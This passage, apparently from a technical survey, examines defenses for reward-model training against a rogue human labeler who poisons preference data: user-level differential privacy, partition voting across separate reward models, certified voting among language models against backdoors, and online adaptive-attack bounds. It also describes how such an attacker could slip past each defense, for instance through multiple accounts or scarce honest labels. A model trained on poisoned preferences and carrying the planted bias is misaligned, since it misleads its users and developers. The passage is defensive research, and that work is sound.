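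Privacy researchers often have labelers randomize their own answers so that the developer never sees the true ones. This protects honest labelers' privacy, but R could skip the randomizing, so a developer who wants to limit any one labeler's influence has to do the randomizing centrally.

Working centrally also allows a cheaper method, which is to add noise to the result of the calculation and leave the labels alone. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, compare the two for a simple reward model. With ten times as many labels, the extra error falls to about a third if every label is randomized first, and to a tenth if the developer adds the noise centrally. (They protect single labels too.)

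#### What protecting a whole user costs

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed a method that protects all of a user's labels at once. It trains the reward model in steps:

1. Pick a random group of users and average the training push from each user's labels, so that everyone counts once however much they labeled.
2. Check that most of these averages lie close together, and stop training if they don't.
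3. Drop users whose average is close to fewer than half of the others, and keep some borderline users at random.
4. Average the rest, add random noise, and update the model.

R's average would probably look unusual if all 200 labels were about wool, so step 3 might drop it, and it might drop Vera's too. The guarantee holds even if step 3 keeps R's average, because the noise has to be large enough to hide any labeler who stays in. It also covers the chatbot, as long as later training uses the labels only through the reward model. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the pure version because it adds a small allowance, set here at 0.00001, to the chance of any outcome.

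The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, treating the data as 1,800 users with 50 labels each. At ε = 3, every private method they tried, including their own, won less than half of its comparisons with the model from before preference training, so the feedback had made the model worse. When they trained a small Gemma model, their method won 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. Private training therefore helped only at a level where the formal limit on R is too loose to be useful. A real rogue may still achieve far less than that limit allows, because each user counts only once and the added noise masks some of their remaining influence, but nobody has measured this with a rogue labeler.

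A smaller crowd makes the problem worse. The privacy part of their error bound is proportional to

1 / (n × √m × ε)

where n is the number of users and m is the number of labels from each. For 100 labelers with 200 labels each, it is nine times as large as for the 1,800 users in the experiment. Having more people helps much more than getting more labels from the same people. When Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of labels fixed at ε = 1 but took 50 from each user instead of five, the noise rose more than sixfold.

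### Separate models that vote

Another way to contain R is to keep R's labels away from most of the system. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' answers by vote. Changing one example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning answer leads by more than twice the number of votes an attacker can change, the attacker can't change the result.

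They divided images by content. Doing the same with comparisons would spread R's 200 labels over every part, so to limit one person's influence, a developer has to divide the labelers instead. In the running example, the developer could split them into five groups of 20 and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. R then affects only one model's vote, however many labels R supplies. A 4–1 result stands, because R can at worst make it 3–2, but a 3–2 result may flip.

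This works well on wool. Suppose each group has about 40 honest labels on the subject. In R's group, R's 200 false labels cut the better answer's share to about 14%. The other four models each learn from honest labels that favor the better answer by roughly 84 to 16, so it should win the vote 4–1. Voting therefore reverses R's earlier win without anyone having to list topics or suspect R.

R's advantage returns as honest labels become scarcer. If honest people have supplied only ten wool labels, two per group, R wins about 12% of the time, assuming the models can learn anything from so few. The other four models have learned nothing about wags. If they vote at random there, R's answer wins 69% of the time.

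R could also open accounts in several groups. R needs three of the five models to win. If the developer assigns accounts at random, three accounts land in three different groups 48% of the time, and five accounts cover at least three groups 90% of the time.

#### The price of splitting the data

Each of the five models trains on only 4,000 of the 20,000 labels, which makes it less accurate. Voting makes up for some of that loss, but less if the models make the same mistakes. With more groups, the vote would tolerate more rogue labelers, but each model would have even fewer labels. With 25 groups, each model would have four labelers and 800 labels.

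In Levine and Feizi's results, the guarantee was much weaker on a harder task. On handwritten digits, they could guarantee their predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, they could do so against only nine. When they trusted the images, they could train the models on all the images and split only the labels among them, and the guarantee then covered over 300 reversed labels. Developers could apply the same idea to reward models by starting them all from the same language model, provided R's labels haven't already influenced it.

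*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is right and the models in the vote learn as efficiently as possible from little data. Nobody knows how close today's reward models come to that efficiency.

#### From votes on answers to a chatbot

The guarantee covers each vote on a pair of answers separately, but the chatbot learns from many thousands of votes. R could flip some of the close ones, and the theorem doesn't limit the combined effect of those flips on the chatbot. Tests before release would have to catch any resulting damage.

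*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) avoids this gap by having several complete language models vote on every token. Because one changed token alters everything after it, the paper offers two guarantees. Stability means an attacker can't change any token in a passage, and validity means an attacker can't force a particular harmful token. Validity is often the more useful guarantee, since a harmless change of wording doesn't matter.

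Voting among models trained on preferences could guarantee stability over stretches of eight tokens. In practical backdoor attacks, it cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. DPO was also much less stable than ordinary training on example answers, which suggests that preference data needs the protection more. But every model in the vote has to run for every token, which takes a lot of computation for a chatbot with many users, whereas voting reward models run only during training.

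### Do these limits hold in a live loop?

Nearly all of this work assumes a fixed dataset. In a live loop, R's earlier labels may already have shaped the models the developer is trying to keep separate, so partition voting would need every reward model to restart from a version that R never influenced. Privacy guarantees also weaken if R labels in every round, because the multipliers for separate rounds compound. Wu and colleagues prove a result for a live loop, but it protects only single labels, and they ran experiments only on fixed data.

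Bose, Lessard and colleagues come closest to a live test in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025). Their learner updates after every data point, and their attacker sees everything that has happened so far before choosing the next false data point. They calculate an upper limit on the average damage such an attacker can do in the long run, then tune the learner to balance that limit against ordinary accuracy. They defend the learner either by adding noise to each update or by applying a penalty that constrains the model.

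In their simplest example, the model is a single number, and each new data point moves it a small step toward that point's value. Honest points average 0, and R always submits 10, the highest value allowed. If 1% of the points come from R, the number settles near 0.1 and stays there however long the loop runs. Adding a penalty that pulls the number toward zero as strongly as the data pulls it toward the data's values would halve R's effect to 0.05, but it would also halve what the model learns from honest people.

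Bose and colleagues applied the method to averages and simple linear classifiers, including a basic reward model trained on HelpSteer, an earlier version of the HelpSteer2 dataset. Their attacker controls the content of the false points but not their timing, because they arrive at random with a fixed probability. The analysis therefore doesn't cover an evening when R is the only person labeling. The mathematics also doesn't yet extend to a language model.

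The table compares the defenses for a project with 20,000 labels from 100 people.

| Defense | What it guarantees | Main cost at this size | Tested in a live loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 labels per account and topic | One account can't outvote honest people on a well-covered topic | Loses most of a specialist's labels | No published test with a rogue |
| rDPO | Corrects random errors on average | About 2.2 times as many labels as clean data would need | No |
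| Trim-K | Limits the effect of any K false labels in a log-linear model | Drops honest comparisons between very different answers | No |
| User-level privacy | Limits how far one account can raise the chance of any outcome | Probably too much noise to learn anything useful | No |
| Five reward models that vote | One account changes at most one vote | Only 4,000 labels per model | No |
| Noise or a penalty on every update | Limits an adaptive attacker's average damage in simple models | Weakens honest labels too | Only with simple learners |

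Little theory covers a rogue labeler who adapts as the loop runs, apart from this work and Ni and Lai's bound. With only 100 labelers, topic caps and voting look like the most practical choices, and a developer could combine them. Both depend on each account belonging to a different person, which the training method can't check.
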